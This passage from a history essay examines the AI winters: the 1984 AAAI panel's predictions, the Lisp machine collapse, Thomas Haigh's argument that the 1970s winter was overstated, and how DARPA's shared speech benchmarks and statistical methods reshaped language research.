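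The rivalry with Japan changed what the promoters of AI had to prove. A company considering an expert system could ask how much money it would save, but a government that feared falling behind only had to believe that the Japanese project might work. The rivalry also influenced private buyers, since Polit mentions the Japanese project alongside XCON's success when he explains why American companies became interested around 1982.

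### The 1984 panel

In 1984 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held its annual meeting in Austin, Texas, and the programme included a discussion of what might go wrong. The transcript, *The Dark Ages of AI* by McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985), gives the views of five panellists:

- Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at *Science*
- Roger Schank, an AI researcher at Yale
- Ronald Ohlander, an official at DARPA
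- B. Chandrasekaran, an AI researcher at Ohio State
- John McDermott, who had built XCON

Drew McDermott of Yale, a different McDermott, introduced them. He asked the audience to imagine that within five years Strategic Computing collapsed because its vehicles failed, the Fifth Generation went nowhere and Japan's government abandoned computing. Every start-up would fail, and large companies such as Texas Instruments and Schlumberger would lose interest. Nobody could get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people were already calling this the "AI Winter". He didn't think even a mild version was likely, but he wanted researchers to discipline themselves and educate the public to prevent it.

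Schank was more worried about science than about the public. He said it was easier to join a start-up or do contract work for a big company than to run a university laboratory, and he called science "the least appealing job on the market right now." He worried that new students might believe a doctorate meant building another expert system. Schank had started a company himself and didn't object to products as long as some people kept working on the hard problems, but he thought researchers had begun to talk as if those problems were solved.

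He also thought a winter would start with large companies, which were setting up AI groups and filling them with people who knew little about AI. The companies' presidents would be disappointed by the groups and complain to senior people at the Defense Department, and research funding would suffer. He thought the press was "completely and utterly irrelevant."

Ohlander said that government funding, once started, tended to continue, and he expected support for AI to grow. He predicted a shake-out among the companies selling AI machines and expert-system technology "in the not too distant future", but he thought a few important successes would keep people interested.

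An audience member asked Ohlander whether DARPA could end another programme the way it had ended its speech programme in the 1970s. Ohlander hadn't been there at the time, but from what he had heard, the agency had sacrificed speech research to pay for newer ideas. He put the chances of a repeat at "nil", partly because the head of DARPA strongly supported AI.

In the middle of the boom, John McDermott, who had built its best example, XCON, doubted that disappointed customers would turn against AI. He thought they would learn what it could do and keep using it. But when an audience member asked for successful expert systems other than his own, he had trouble answering. He named several but admitted that he didn't know how much their owners used them or how much money they saved. He said DEC had four or five more in use, though they were newer or less widely used than XCON.

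Chandrasekaran expected an "AI dusk" and thought it might be healthier than the boom. He objected to the belief that a simple program could do anything if it ran 30,000 rules instead of a few hundred. XCON's maintainers later struggled with 6,200 rules.

Several panellists described a shortage of qualified people. Schank quoted a DARPA representative who complained that the agency had more research money than researchers to give it to. Ohlander said that the government paid high prices because good people were scarce, and sometimes paid for several attempts at the same system. The shortage doesn't seem to have lowered anyone's expectations. Companies instead gave the work to less qualified staff, and Chandrasekaran expected AI to get the blame when those staff failed.

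Later accounts sometimes get the speakers wrong. A 2014 copy of Wikipedia's article *AI winter* says that Schank and Marvin Minsky, the MIT researcher, warned the audience about the coming winter, but Minsky doesn't speak in the transcript. Waldrop mentions meeting him earlier that week at a seminar organised by the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, which might be how the mistake began. The article also describes a winter as pessimism spreading from researchers to the press and then to funders, but Schank's version didn't include the press.

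### How much of the worst case came true

Drew McDermott's five-year period ended in 1989, but some of the failures on his list took longer, so 1993 is a fairer date for checking it.

| Worst case | Situation by about 1993 |
|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses as its vehicles fail | DARPA dropped the vehicle in 1987 but kept a reduced programme going until 1993 |
| The Fifth Generation fails and Japan's government leaves computing at once | The project failed commercially, but the government funded it for the planned ten years |
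| Every start-up fails | Most of the companies built around the Lisp language failed, though a few survived |
| Large companies lose interest | Texas Instruments and Xerox left the field, while AT&T was introducing a new system |
| Nobody can get money for AI | False: US federal spending on AI research was still rising in 1988 |
| Everyone renames their projects | Some researchers did |

The commercial predictions were the most accurate, but the prediction about research money was wrong, at least in the United States in the late 1980s. Haigh's claim in Communications of the ACM that the predicted disaster was happening "just as described" by the end of the decade is therefore too strong.

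AT&T was an exception because its engineers knew about XCON's problems and built a configuration program anyway, using a language that could automatically detect many contradictions in the product knowledge. AT&T had usually needed seven to fourteen days to get the specifications for one complex telephone product to the factory. Wright and colleagues reported that the new system could send a valid order immediately. The company still had plenty of maintenance to do because some of its products changed almost as quickly as DEC's. Expert systems could evidently still be worth the trouble for a large company with complicated products, even after most of the excitement had gone.

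### Lisp machines and the start-ups

Most American AI researchers wrote their programs in Lisp, a language designed for handling symbols. It ran slowly on ordinary computers, so two companies that grew out of MIT, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., sold expensive workstations with processors built for it. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), a study of the decade's AI companies, includes both.

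The government was one of the Lisp machine companies' customers. According to the Good Science Project's *Strategic Computing's Machine Acquisition Program*, Ohlander used Strategic Computing money to buy Lisp machines for researchers who couldn't otherwise afford them, with mixed results. Public money therefore supported both the research and the companies that supplied it.

By 1987 customers had cheaper alternatives to Lisp machines. Sun Microsystems and other companies sold general-purpose workstations that were becoming as fast, and firms such as Lucid and Franz sold versions of Lisp that ran on them. Desktop computers could also run rule-based software. The Lisp machine market, worth roughly half a billion dollars, collapsed within about a year. Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. failed, and Lucid eventually did too, even though its software ran on the workstations that had replaced Lisp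 machines.

Disappointment with AI can't fully explain the collapse of the Lisp machine makers. A customer who replaced a Lisp machine with a Sun workstation might have been happy with Lisp and expert systems and just wanted to pay less. The makers had bet that special hardware would stay well ahead of ordinary hardware, but ordinary hardware improved too quickly. Although their collapse is usually counted as part of the AI winter, it came with a large fall in equipment prices for anyone who still wanted to do AI.

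Companies selling expert-system software had a different problem. Computers had become cheap enough for their customers to buy, but the customers still had to find and pay people to maintain the rules. Interest in expert systems fell quickly. In the late 1980s, English-language books mentioned them about as often as artificial intelligence, but mentions of expert systems then fell even faster than mentions of AI.

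### DARPA changes direction

DARPA gave up on its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987. The programme's disappointing results and the Reagan administration's budget cuts both gave the agency reason to lower its ambitions. Some of the research was still useful, because later self-driving vehicle projects built on work that DARPA had funded at Carnegie Mellon's Navlab.

The agency's leaders then concentrated on high-performance computing, meaning very fast machines for numerical problems. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) says they chose "to sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet". The programme had set out to make machines reason, but the layers at the bottom of its pyramid turned out to be useful without the intelligence at the top.

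This looks a lot like Ohlander's explanation of what had happened to speech research. DARPA officials had wanted to fund something newer, and the older programme lost out. In 1984 Ohlander had relied on the support of the agency's head, but DARPA's leaders and priorities changed. His broader prediction about government money proved more accurate.

Schank's prediction is harder to judge. Large companies lost patience with their AI groups, as he expected. But DARPA had its own disappointing projects and a smaller budget, so it had enough reason to change course without complaints from company presidents.

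### What happened to the rivalry

The competing government programmes ended one at a time, not by agreement, and nobody had much reason to replace them with bigger ones. Alvey ended in 1990 without funding for a second phase. The Fifth Generation project advanced the study of parallel logic programming over its ten years but produced no product that threatened American computer companies. Feigenbaum's argument for a national effort had depended on that threat.

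American officials still cared about leading the world in computing, but their view of which computers mattered had changed. The move to high-performance computing let DARPA keep competing without claiming that machines would soon think.

It is hard to say how much of the change came from disappointment with AI. Japan's economy slowed sharply in the early 1990s and the Cold War ended, so Americans would probably have worried less about Japanese industry and spent less on military research anyway. The programmes also continued after much of the initial enthusiasm had faded. Governments had taken only about two years to enter the race, but Strategic Computing lasted more than five years after DARPA gave up the vehicle.

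MCC, the American consortium, began to fall apart in 1994. Cyc moved to a private company, which eventually expanded it to 30 million rules.

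## The view that the winters were smaller than remembered

In his December 2023 column in Communications of the ACM, Thomas Haigh argues that there was no real AI winter in the 1970s. In his view, the cuts of that decade hurt a few famous laboratories while the rest of the field kept growing, and people later mistook those laboratories' experience for everyone's. He accepts that the expert-systems market later collapsed and that a real winter followed.

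### Whose winter it was

ARPA's large, informally agreed contracts had gone to only a few institutions, so those institutions had the most to lose when the agency became stricter. Their researchers and graduates were also the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs. Haigh thinks this is why their bad decade came to be remembered as the whole field's. He adds that the usual dates, 1974 to 1980, seem to come more from online summaries such as Wikipedia's than from historians.

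Haigh illustrates this small circle's influence with an example from Pamela McCorduck, who wrote the first major history of AI. Six of the nine invited speakers at the main international AI conference in 1977 were Herbert Simon, Marvin Minsky, John McCarthy, two of Simon's former students, and a student of one of those two. Nearly 1,000 people had registered for the conference, and presumably very few of them published their memories of the 1970s.

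Haigh returned to the subject in January 2026 on the podcast *Intelligent Machines*. According to TWiT's *Why "Artificial Intelligence" Is Mostly a Marketing Term*, an AI-written summary reviewed by a person, he traced the story to MIT insiders who, in the 1990s, described the late 1970s as a worldwide retreat. He also said that the early panel discussions of an "AI winter" hadn't mentioned a previous one. But an audience member at the 1984 panel asked whether DARPA might end another programme the way it had ended speech research, so researchers remembered the cuts even if they didn't yet call them a winter.

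### Membership in the 1970s

Haigh's best evidence is the membership of SIGART, the special interest group for AI within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large American society for computer scientists. SIGART grew from 1,241 members in 1973, the year of the Lighthill report, to 3,500 by mid-1978, when one ACM member in eleven belonged to it.

| | Period | Growth over the period | Average growth per year |
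|---|---|---|---|
| SIGART members | 1969–1973 | about 2 times | 19% |
| SIGART members | 1973–1978 | 2.8 times | 23% |
| All ACM members | 1969–1978 | less than 1.5 times | under 5% |
| US bachelor's degrees in computer science | 1971–1981 | 6.3 times | 20% |

AI did very well compared with the ACM as a whole. By these figures, at most about one ACM member in forty belonged to SIGART in 1969.

Degree figures in Haigh's February 2024 column in Communications of the ACM make SIGART's growth less remarkable. American universities awarded 2,388 computer science degrees in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later. SIGART grew at about the same rate, so AI may only have kept its share of a fast-growing supply of young computer scientists. Even so, a field in a deep winter would probably have lost some of that share.

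Membership shows interest in AI, but it is a poor measure of what work people had the money to do. A few years later, the SIGART Bulletin described American AI as a few highly visible sites, many smaller ones, and some people scattered across other fields who thought AI might be relevant to them. In the membership total, an engineer who joined out of curiosity about the newsletter counted the same as a researcher who had just lost a grant.

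Peter Hart was one of the researchers who lost their funding. When ARPA money for the robot project at the Stanford Research Institute ran out, he moved into expert systems. He later ran an AI laboratory for the oil-services company Schlumberger and co-founded a start-up in 1983. A count of AI researchers would have shown no change when his project ended, because he stayed in the field.

The community was also confident enough to want independence, and in 1979 it founded the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. SIGART's chair, Lee Erman, complained at the time that an ACM group needed ACM's approval for its budgets, new publications and dealings with outside organisations.

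### Counting a phrase in books

Haigh's other source for the 1970s is Google's Ngram Viewer, which charts how often a phrase appears in a large collection of books. Growth in the use of the phrase "artificial intelligence" stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, recovered by 1970 and continued steadily through 1980. This is almost the reverse of the usual story, which has a golden age in the 1960s and a winter in the 1970s.

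There are also reasons to be careful with phrase counts. ARPA was spending generously on AI in the mid-1960s, so the count clearly didn't track funding. It doesn't measure approval either, because critics use the phrase as often as enthusiasts do, and several books attacking AI appeared in this period. "Cybernetics" and "automata", older words for neighbouring subjects, became much less common in the 1970s. Some authors may have switched to the newer term, which would make AI's growth look larger than it was.

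Counts of the phrase "artificial intelligence" may exaggerate the decline during the later winter, because they can miss research that few people at the time would have called AI. For example, in 2009, while use of the phrase was still falling, the neural-network researcher Geoffrey Hinton started a summer project at Microsoft on transcribing speech. Within months, he and two students matched a system that the company had worked on for more than a decade.

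The linguist Emily Bender argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the term "artificial intelligence" doesn't refer to a coherent set of technologies. If she is right, counting uses of the phrase can't measure how any particular technology was doing. The count can still show whether AI was fashionable, and it was out of fashion for about twenty years.

### Conference attendance after 1986

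Conference attendance is a better measure of active researchers than a phrase count, because somebody has to pay for each trip. Haigh reports in his November 2024 column in Communications of the ACM that combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from a peak in 1986 and reached its lowest point around 1999. It didn't fully recover until the early 2010s, so it stayed below the peak for about 25 years, much longer than the usual dates for the winter, 1987 to 1993, suggest.

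The peak was unusually high, though. By 1984 the American association's annual meeting was starting to feel like a trade show, full of start-ups and corporate groups that had only just discovered AI. Many of them had no reason to come back once the market collapsed, so some of the fall came from salespeople and customers leaving.

Researchers also had more conferences to choose from. Two general meetings dominated the field in the 1980s, but by the time attendance recovered there were about a dozen, on subjects such as robots and computer vision. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems started in 1987, just after the peak, and by the 2010s it was much larger than the American association's meeting. So the depth of the slump depends partly on which conferences count as AI.

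Haigh found no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses or that established AI professors left for other areas in large numbers. But grants became harder to get, which meant fewer opportunities for graduate students and recent PhDs. Professors with permanent jobs could keep teaching AI through the 1990s even if they couldn't pay for many assistants. This would help explain why AI teaching held up so much better than attendance.

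### South Korea

Haigh's evidence comes mostly from the United States, and he suspects that English-language histories have treated AI as an almost entirely Anglo-American subject. His counterexample is South Korea. *Hangul and the “Spring” of Artificial Intelligence Research in South Korea* (Shin, 2018) describes the late 1980s and early 1990s as very prosperous years for Korean researchers. From the late 1980s the government funded brain researchers who had begun to work on AI.

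The rising count of Korean publications covers the keywords "brain" and "neuro" as well as "artificial intelligence", so it includes some work that American researchers would have called neuroscience. Still, Korea had its own reason to invest. Shin explains in a later journal article, *The Spring of Artificial Intelligence in Its Global Winter*, that researchers there built the field around processing the Korean language. Korea's need for software that could handle Korean had little to do with American buyers' disappointment in expert systems.

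AI "was not always flourishing" in Korea, according to *Humans and Machines in the Evolution of AI in Korea*, an overview in *AI Magazine*.

*Learning from AI Winter* (Shin, 2018) describes a group of Korean scholars who had studied AI abroad, mostly in the United States, and had seen enthusiasm for it turn into disillusionment in the late 1970s. They returned to Korea in the early 1980s wary of praising AI too much. In 1985 they organised a study group, which published a newsletter meant to give accurate information about the field.

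Their experience is a problem for Haigh's argument because it suggests that people noticed the gloom of the 1970s at the time, and that it was not just a story from the 1990s. However, they may have studied at the laboratories that were losing money. Their experience also suggests that funding for AI can grow without extravagant promises.

### When the work gets a new name

AI work often continued under another name, which makes the later winter hard to measure. Haigh now treats AI as a brand as well as a field of research, and this is the central thread of his next book, which he lists for 2027 with the working title *The Brand That Wouldn't Die*. In *The History of AI*, his slides for a workshop in Vienna, he claims that whether people called a technology AI depended more on who paid for it and where they built it than on how it worked. For example, ARPA and IBM both worked on speech recognition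 in the 1970s, but ARPA classed its programme as AI, while IBM didn't think of its own project that way.

Software firms kept selling rule-based software after the boom, but under a different name. Suppose a company has a rule that any order above a customer's credit limit must go to a manager. In 1985 a software firm might have put this rule in an expert system. In the 1990s it would have sold much the same thing as "business logic". The company's orders would still have gone to the manager, but a count of expert systems would no longer have included the software.

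Textbook writers had left neural-network research out of AI by the 1980s, and many neural-network researchers called their work "pattern recognition" or "machine learning" instead. *To Have Done with The Metaphor of Summers and Winters* (Galanos, 2023), a preprint, cites earlier historical work which found that a long controversy with mainstream AI had led these researchers to avoid the label. They also had their own conferences and journals. In 2011 Michael Wooldridge, who was chairing the main European AI conference, invited machine-learning specialists to join its programme committee, but few were interested.

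People may have stopped calling the technology AI without expecting less of it. Some expected a great deal of neural networks. Jasper Lupo led a DARPA study of them in 1988, shortly after the agency had given up its self-driving vehicle. He wrote that they would "provide the next major advance in computing technology." Lupo had lost patience with one method but was already hopeful about another, which he presented as separate from AI.

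But hopes for a general thinking machine did fall. In 1991 the MIT robot builder Rodney Brooks wrote that "Nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more." He thought researchers had retreated into specialised problems. He was exaggerating, since Doug Lenat was still working on Cyc, but the claim would have seemed odd in 1984.

Galanos goes further than Haigh and suggests that talk of an AI winter may be more of a rhetorical device than a sign that the technology had stalled. But one of his examples is evidence against this. In 1989 DARPA officials drafted a plan for a second phase of Strategic Computing that replaced the goal of "machine intelligence" with "software". Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, the programme's historians, thought this small change of wording showed that the optimism of the early 1980s had given way to a more sober view. They are probably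 right, because software is a much less ambitious goal than machine intelligence.

Renaming and lower expectations therefore often went together. Companies that bought software sold as "business logic" didn't expect it to think, so they had no reason to be disappointed when it didn't.

### Money and the leading laboratories

Haigh's critics could reply that headcounts are the wrong measure, because a handful of laboratories mattered more than everybody else. They had most of the money and the expensive computers, and they shaped what other people learned. Haigh found seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977, and all eight of their authors had degrees from MIT or Stanford. If these laboratories had to give up their most ambitious projects, a few thousand new SIGART members couldn't replace that work.

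A field's membership and funding could move in opposite directions. Suppose a country has three large AI laboratories, each with 100 people and $3 million a year, and fifty small groups, each with five people and $50,000 a year. The government then halves the large laboratories' budgets, and each lays off 30 people. Meanwhile, the number of small groups doubles. The field grows from 550 people to 710 while its total funding falls from $11.5 million to $9.5 million, so whether a historian finds a boom or a cut depends on which of the two they measure.

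Leading AI researchers also lost prestige. They had won four of the first ten Turing Awards, computing's highest honour, but after 1975 they did not win another until 1994. Specialists in theoretical computer science won nine in between. Haigh mentions this himself but warns that major awards come years after the research.

In Haigh's favour, the most important work didn't always happen at the leading laboratories. The revival of neural networks took place largely outside MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. Hinton was at Carnegie Mellon but soon left for Toronto, partly because he objected to American computer scientists' involvement in missile defence.

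The best test would be a record of what ARPA and the National Science Foundation spent on AI in each year of the 1970s, divided by laboratory and corrected for inflation. American prices rose by nearly half between 1973 and 1978, so a laboratory whose grant stayed the same would have lost about a third of its buying power. If total spending stayed steady while the top laboratories' share fell, Haigh would be right about money as well as people. He doesn't offer figures like these, and the federal totals that show AI spending still rising in 1988 are too late to test his claim about the 1970s. Nobody seems to have published a detailed reply to him.

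Haigh calls his two sources a first step, and they don't show that funding held up in the 1970s. But an AI winter requires a sharp fall in public interest as well as in funding, and he has good evidence that American interest kept growing. I think he is right that the United States had no AI winter in the 1970s. That decade may be a closer precedent for a hardware shortage than the 1990s, since the leading laboratories had trouble paying for their work while more and more people wanted to join the field.

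## The view that the winters improved research

Haigh argues in Communications of the ACM that the winter after the expert-systems boom did the field some good. He says that as people lost faith in rule-based systems, other ideas had room to grow and AI became more pluralistic.

Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at Oxford, told readers of a December 2025 New York Times opinion article not to fear the end of an AI bubble. The article also ran in DT Next as *Course correction*. He thinks the failure of the 1980s rule-based systems pushed researchers towards programs that learned from examples and coped better with uncertainty. Progress became easier to measure, and the field stopped relying on one approach. People lost jobs and laboratories closed, but in his view scientists developed better habits.

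In *A Pendulum Swung Too Far*, the computational linguist Kenneth Church (2007) recalls that his field was in a severe funding winter in the early 1990s, which made people fairly receptive to an approach that promised reliable results.

Frey also offers a general theory, which economists call directed technical change, that people invent ways to use less of something when it becomes scarce. His best example is the Mississippi flood of 1927. Up to four-fifths of families left some of the flooded cotton counties, and landlords there adopted tractors faster than those in neighbouring counties. But the landlords were short of workers and still had buyers for their cotton. AI companies in the late 1980s, by contrast, were losing customers while computers were getting cheaper. The flood looks more like a hardware shortage than like the winter Frey uses it to explain, so his claim about the winter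 needs separate evidence.

The claim is that AI became both more empirical and more varied. Most of the evidence that it became more empirical comes from speech and language research.

### Demonstrations and patient money

Senior researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), a history of language processing, remembered DARPA's early support as "patient money" that didn't require results. They presented their work through small "toy" demonstrations. Audiences were impressed if no machine had done the task before, and this worked well enough because everybody knew everybody. But a program's author picks the examples for a demonstration, so a sponsor can't tell from it how the program would do on others.

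John Pierce, who had chaired the ALPAC committee, made a similar complaint about speech recognition in a 1969 letter to an acoustics journal. He compared the researchers to "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers" and wrote that a typical project was "an experience, not an experiment." Church says the letter discouraged funding. If so, the effect on DARPA was brief, because it began its five-year speech programme two years later.

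That programme did have numerical targets, but its groups used different grammars, so their scores weren't comparable.

### DARPA's return to speech

The linguist Mark Liberman describes 1975 to 1986 as a funding winter for speech recognition and machine translation in the United States. In *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (2019), Church and Hestness credit Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, with restarting funding in the mid-1980s by emphasising evaluation. They believe no other kind of programme could have won funding at the time, at least in America.

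Wayne's method was shared evaluation, in which a neutral body regularly tested all funded groups on the same task, using the same data and score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) finds many of the same principles in Bill Highleyman's 1959 doctoral thesis on recognising handwritten characters, but DARPA had the money and authority to make other people follow them.

The first test took place in March 1987. In *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (1987), David Pallett of the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, describes the rules and how he chose the material. BBN wrote 2,200 sentences about managing naval ships, and Texas Instruments recorded people reading them. Developers could train their systems on about half of the recordings, and the rest were for testing.

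To test systems meant to recognize anyone's speech, Pallett's bureau picked 100 recordings, ten each from seven men and three women, and sent them to the two participating laboratories, Carnegie Mellon and BBN, in the last week of February. (Systems trained on one person's voice had a separate set of 100.) The laboratories couldn't skip difficult sentences or tune their systems on the test recordings. They also had to run every sentence with and without a grammar, changing nothing else. Without a grammar, any of about 1,000 words could follow any other, so the search was equally hard for both systems. Pallett also specified how to count words, with Hong Kong as one and Bering Strait as two.

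The test was still flawed because both laboratories had the text of all 2,200 sentences, including those in the test, and in some cases their developers had fitted grammars to them. The systems were also slow, processing only three to five sentences in half an hour when visitors read aloud to them.

### Working out a word error rate

The main score in later tests was the word error rate. To find it, a scorer lines up the system's output with an accurate transcript and counts the wrong words (substitutions, *S*), the missing words (deletions, *D*) and the extra words (insertions, *I*). If the transcript has *N* words, then

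word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

Suppose someone says "Show the ships in the Bering Strait" and the system returns "Show ships in the bearing strait now".

| Transcript | show | the | ships | in | the | Bering | Strait | – |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | show | – | ships | in | the | bearing | strait | now |
| Error | | deletion | | | | substitution | | insertion |

The system made three errors on a seven-word sentence, so its word error rate is 3/7, or 43%.

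The 100 sentences in the 1987 test had 836 words. If a system made 60 substitutions, 25 deletions and 15 insertions, its word error rate would be 100/836, or 12.0%. But under the 1987 rules, laboratories were asked to report the percentage of words they got right and could choose whether to report how many words the system had inserted. This system would have got 751 words right, or 89.8%, which suggests an error rate of about 10% because it leaves out the 15 insertions that word error rate counts.

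A test of 836 words is also too small to distinguish systems with similar scores. Even if every word were an independent trial, chance could move a 12% score by about two points either way. Mistakes tend to cluster in particular sentences and speakers, so the real uncertainty would be larger.

### How error rates moved

After error rates fell on each speech recognition task, DARPA's managers set a harder one. By the time Pallett reported the *DARPA February 1992 Pilot Corpus CSR "Dry Run" Benchmark Test Results* (1992), the groups were moving from sentences about ships and air travel to sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, which had a much larger vocabulary. The speakers were still reading aloud in good conditions. The next task used radio and television broadcasts, with music, background noise and unscripted talk.

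In a 1995 pilot test on a radio business programme, the best system had a word error rate of 27%. In 1998, IBM's system had the best result on broadcast news, with an error rate of 13.5%. The rate had roughly halved in three years, though the two tests used different broadcasts. IBM's lead over systems from Cambridge and a French laboratory was not statistically significant, and its system needed about 2,000 hours (83 days) of computing to transcribe one hour of speech. Another system took under ten hours, with an error rate of 16.1%.

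This was far safer for a sponsor than a demonstration. The researchers couldn't choose the examples or change the score afterwards, and a group that had promised too much would have its result listed next to everyone else's. A programme manager could also show the falling error rates to whoever controlled the budget.

Some speech researchers hated DARPA's twice-yearly tests. According to Liberman, they compared the testing to being back in first grade, where teachers tell you exactly what to do and then test you over and over. But a fixed score let them see at once whether a small change helped. People who had objected to two tests a year began testing themselves every hour, and some groups joined without DARPA money.

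### What the tests did to language research

DARPA and the Navy used similar tests for written language. In the Message Understanding Conferences, programs read reports and filled in forms about the events the reports described. Attendees had to enter a program.

*Towards a Computational History of the ACL* (Anderson, McFarland and Jurafsky, 2012) sorted computational linguistics papers from 1980 to 2008 into 73 topics and tracked which authors moved between topics and when. The years of government testing, 1989 to 1994, stood out as a distinct period. Researchers came into the tests from older work on grammar and meaning, and many left them for work on probability.

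More people stayed in the field, too. Anderson and colleagues compared the authors active in each three-year period with those active in the next, and the overlap jumped when the tests began. It fell after they ended but stayed above its old level. Among the 50 most prolific authors who first appeared in 1989, 25 were speech researchers. Sixteen of them never published at the field's conferences after the tests ended, and the other nine stayed.

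Those figures are consistent with the idea that the tests helped spread statistical methods from speech to the rest of language research, but they don't show that the tests started the change. Church cites an earlier analysis of the same archive that traces the shift to statistics to two papers from 1988, one from IBM and the other his own.

### IBM's speech group

IBM's work on speech recognition went back to the 1970s. The company was losing business to makers of smaller computers, and speech recognition seemed likely to need its large ones. Fred Jelinek, who joked that the system improved every time he fired a linguist, led a group there that gave up trying to program knowledge of language into the computer.

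His group treated recognition as a problem of probability. Given a recording *A*, the program looks for the word sequence *W* that makes this product as large as possible:

P(*W*) × P(*A* | *W*)

The first term is the probability that someone would say those words, which the program estimates from a large collection of text. The second is the probability of hearing that sound if someone said them.

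Suppose a speech recognition program has identified the word "legal" and must choose between "right" and "write" for the next word. The two sound the same, so the audio doesn't help. But in the program's training text, "legal" is followed by "right" 300 times and by "write" once, as a typing error. The program therefore rates "right" as 300 times as likely, without using any facts about law or rules of grammar.

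This takes a huge amount of text, which was hard to find in electronic form before the web. IBM was lucky to have 100 million machine-readable words of legal documents from an antitrust case it had been fighting.

Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that by 1984 IBM could reliably transcribe speech with a 5,000-word vocabulary, although a mainframe needed all night to process each sentence. In the late 1980s the company applied the same statistical approach to translation, again with excellent results. By about 1992 statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules in mainstream language processing.

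### Pearl's networks and a new textbook

Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles, brought probability into AI by a different route. In the mid-1980s he was looking for a way to represent uncertain knowledge. Some expert systems attached confidence scores to their conclusions, but calculated the scores using fairly arbitrary rules.

Pearl's answer was the Bayesian network, a diagram in which each circle stands for something that may or may not be true, and arrows run from causes to effects. Each circle has a table giving its probability for every combination of its direct causes. The program multiplies the matching entries from all the tables to get the probability of a complete situation.

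Take a car that fails to start only if its battery is flat or its tank is empty. On a given morning, there is a 10% chance that the battery is flat and an independent 5% chance that the tank is empty. The chance that the car won't start is 1 − (0.90 × 0.95), or 14.5%. If it doesn't start, the chance of a flat battery rises to 0.10/0.145, or 69%. But if the driver then finds that the tank is empty, the chance of a flat battery drops back to 10%, because the empty tank already explains the problem.

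An expert system with the rule "IF the car won't start, THEN suspect the battery" would still point to the battery when the fuel tank was empty, unless somebody had written another rule about fuel. In a Bayesian network that includes both causes, evidence of an empty tank lowers the calculated probability of a battery fault without a separate rule.

Pearl published his book on the method in 1988. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig gave probability a central place in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which quickly became the standard undergraduate textbook. They organised the subject around the "agent", which is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, even a thermostat. An ideal agent chooses the action with the best expected result, given what it knows. The book still had chapters on logic and search, and one of its 27 chapters covered neural networks.

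Russell later said that within a few years of Pearl's work, leading researchers from both the logical and the neural-network camps had adopted probability. He was not a neutral observer, but most students used his textbook, which would have helped spread the use of probability.

### Checking the dates

If the collapse of the expert-systems market in 1987 caused these changes, they should have begun after it. Most didn't.

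| Development | Date | Situation in 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical speech recognition at IBM | 1970s | Working system since 1984 |
| Workshops on machine learning | from 1981 | Already established |
| Bayesian networks | mid-1980s | Pearl's book a year away |
| DARPA's shared speech tests | draft plans by December 1985 | First test in March |
| Statistical papers in computational linguistics | from 1988 | Just about to appear |
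| Workshop on Very Large Corpora | 1993 | Not yet founded |
| Russell and Norvig's textbook | 1995 | Not yet published |

The DARPA dates fit Frey's account especially poorly. At the height of the boom, Strategic Computing itself produced an early draft on how to evaluate AI systems. DARPA's *Speech Recognition* (1986) collects papers from a workshop it sponsored in Palo Alto that February, more than a year before the first test. In those years DARPA was also paying for a self-driving vehicle and for researchers' Lisp machines, so it was still willing to fund ambitious AI. If Wayne couldn't have sold any other kind of programme, this was probably because speech and translation had already disappointed their sponsors.

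That earlier disappointment is the best candidate for a slowdown that changed research. Sponsors had dropped speech research in the 1970s, partly because they couldn't tell what they were getting, and Wayne won them back by letting them check. But this slump was much narrower than an AI winter, because it affected a couple of subjects while AI as a whole was growing.

The later winter seems mainly to have made room for methods that already existed. Church writes of his group's statistical work in the early 1990s, "All we wanted was a seat at the table." The group founded the Workshop on Very Large Corpora because the main conference had little space for such work. If rule-based systems had still been attracting money and students, the group might have waited much longer for acceptance.

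In an earlier explanation, written in 1993 with Robert Mercer of IBM, Church said the most immediate reason for the revival was probably the amount of text available. A collection of a million words had counted as large ten years before, but by 1993 many places had hundreds of millions. He added the funding winter in his later account. The two explanations are compatible, since the text made the methods work and the winter made people willing to listen, but the text would have become available without the winter.

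The methods credited to the winters would very likely have developed without them. IBM had a commercial reason to pursue speech recognition and didn't depend on DARPA or on the reputation of AI. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, notes that journals on pattern recognition flourished in the 1970s, largely outside AI. Computers were also getting cheaper, which favoured methods that needed a lot of calculation.

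Church has another explanation that doesn't require a winter. He suggests that language research swings every couple of decades between empiricism, which starts from data, and rationalism, which starts from theory. It was empiricist in the 1950s, rationalist in the 1970s and empiricist again in the 1990s. Church and Liberman (2021), in *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, likewise call the statistical turn a revival of 1950s empiricism. But Church admits that he presented this pattern to make a point, and it suggested a return to rationalism in the 2010s. Instead, the field turned to deep learning, which relies even more heavily on data.

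A winter can't produce the ideas a field is missing, either. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026) argues that the leading methods of both periods had reached mathematical limits on what they could represent, compute or learn from limited data. It also argues that later progress lasted only because new mathematics and new methods eased those limits. The paper says the limits didn't cause the winters by themselves. If its account is right, cutting budgets and waiting would not have been enough to produce lasting progress.

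### More varied, for a while

The strongest evidence for variety in research comes from the 1990s. Rodney Brooks thought robots should react directly to the world, as insects do, instead of building a detailed model of it and planning every move. By the early 2000s, iRobot, the company he founded with his students, had put millions of robotic vacuum cleaners into people's homes. Other researchers used genetic algorithms, which test many candidate solutions, combine parts of the better ones and repeat. Tom Ray, an ecologist, built a virtual computer in which small programs copied themselves, mutated and competed for processor time.

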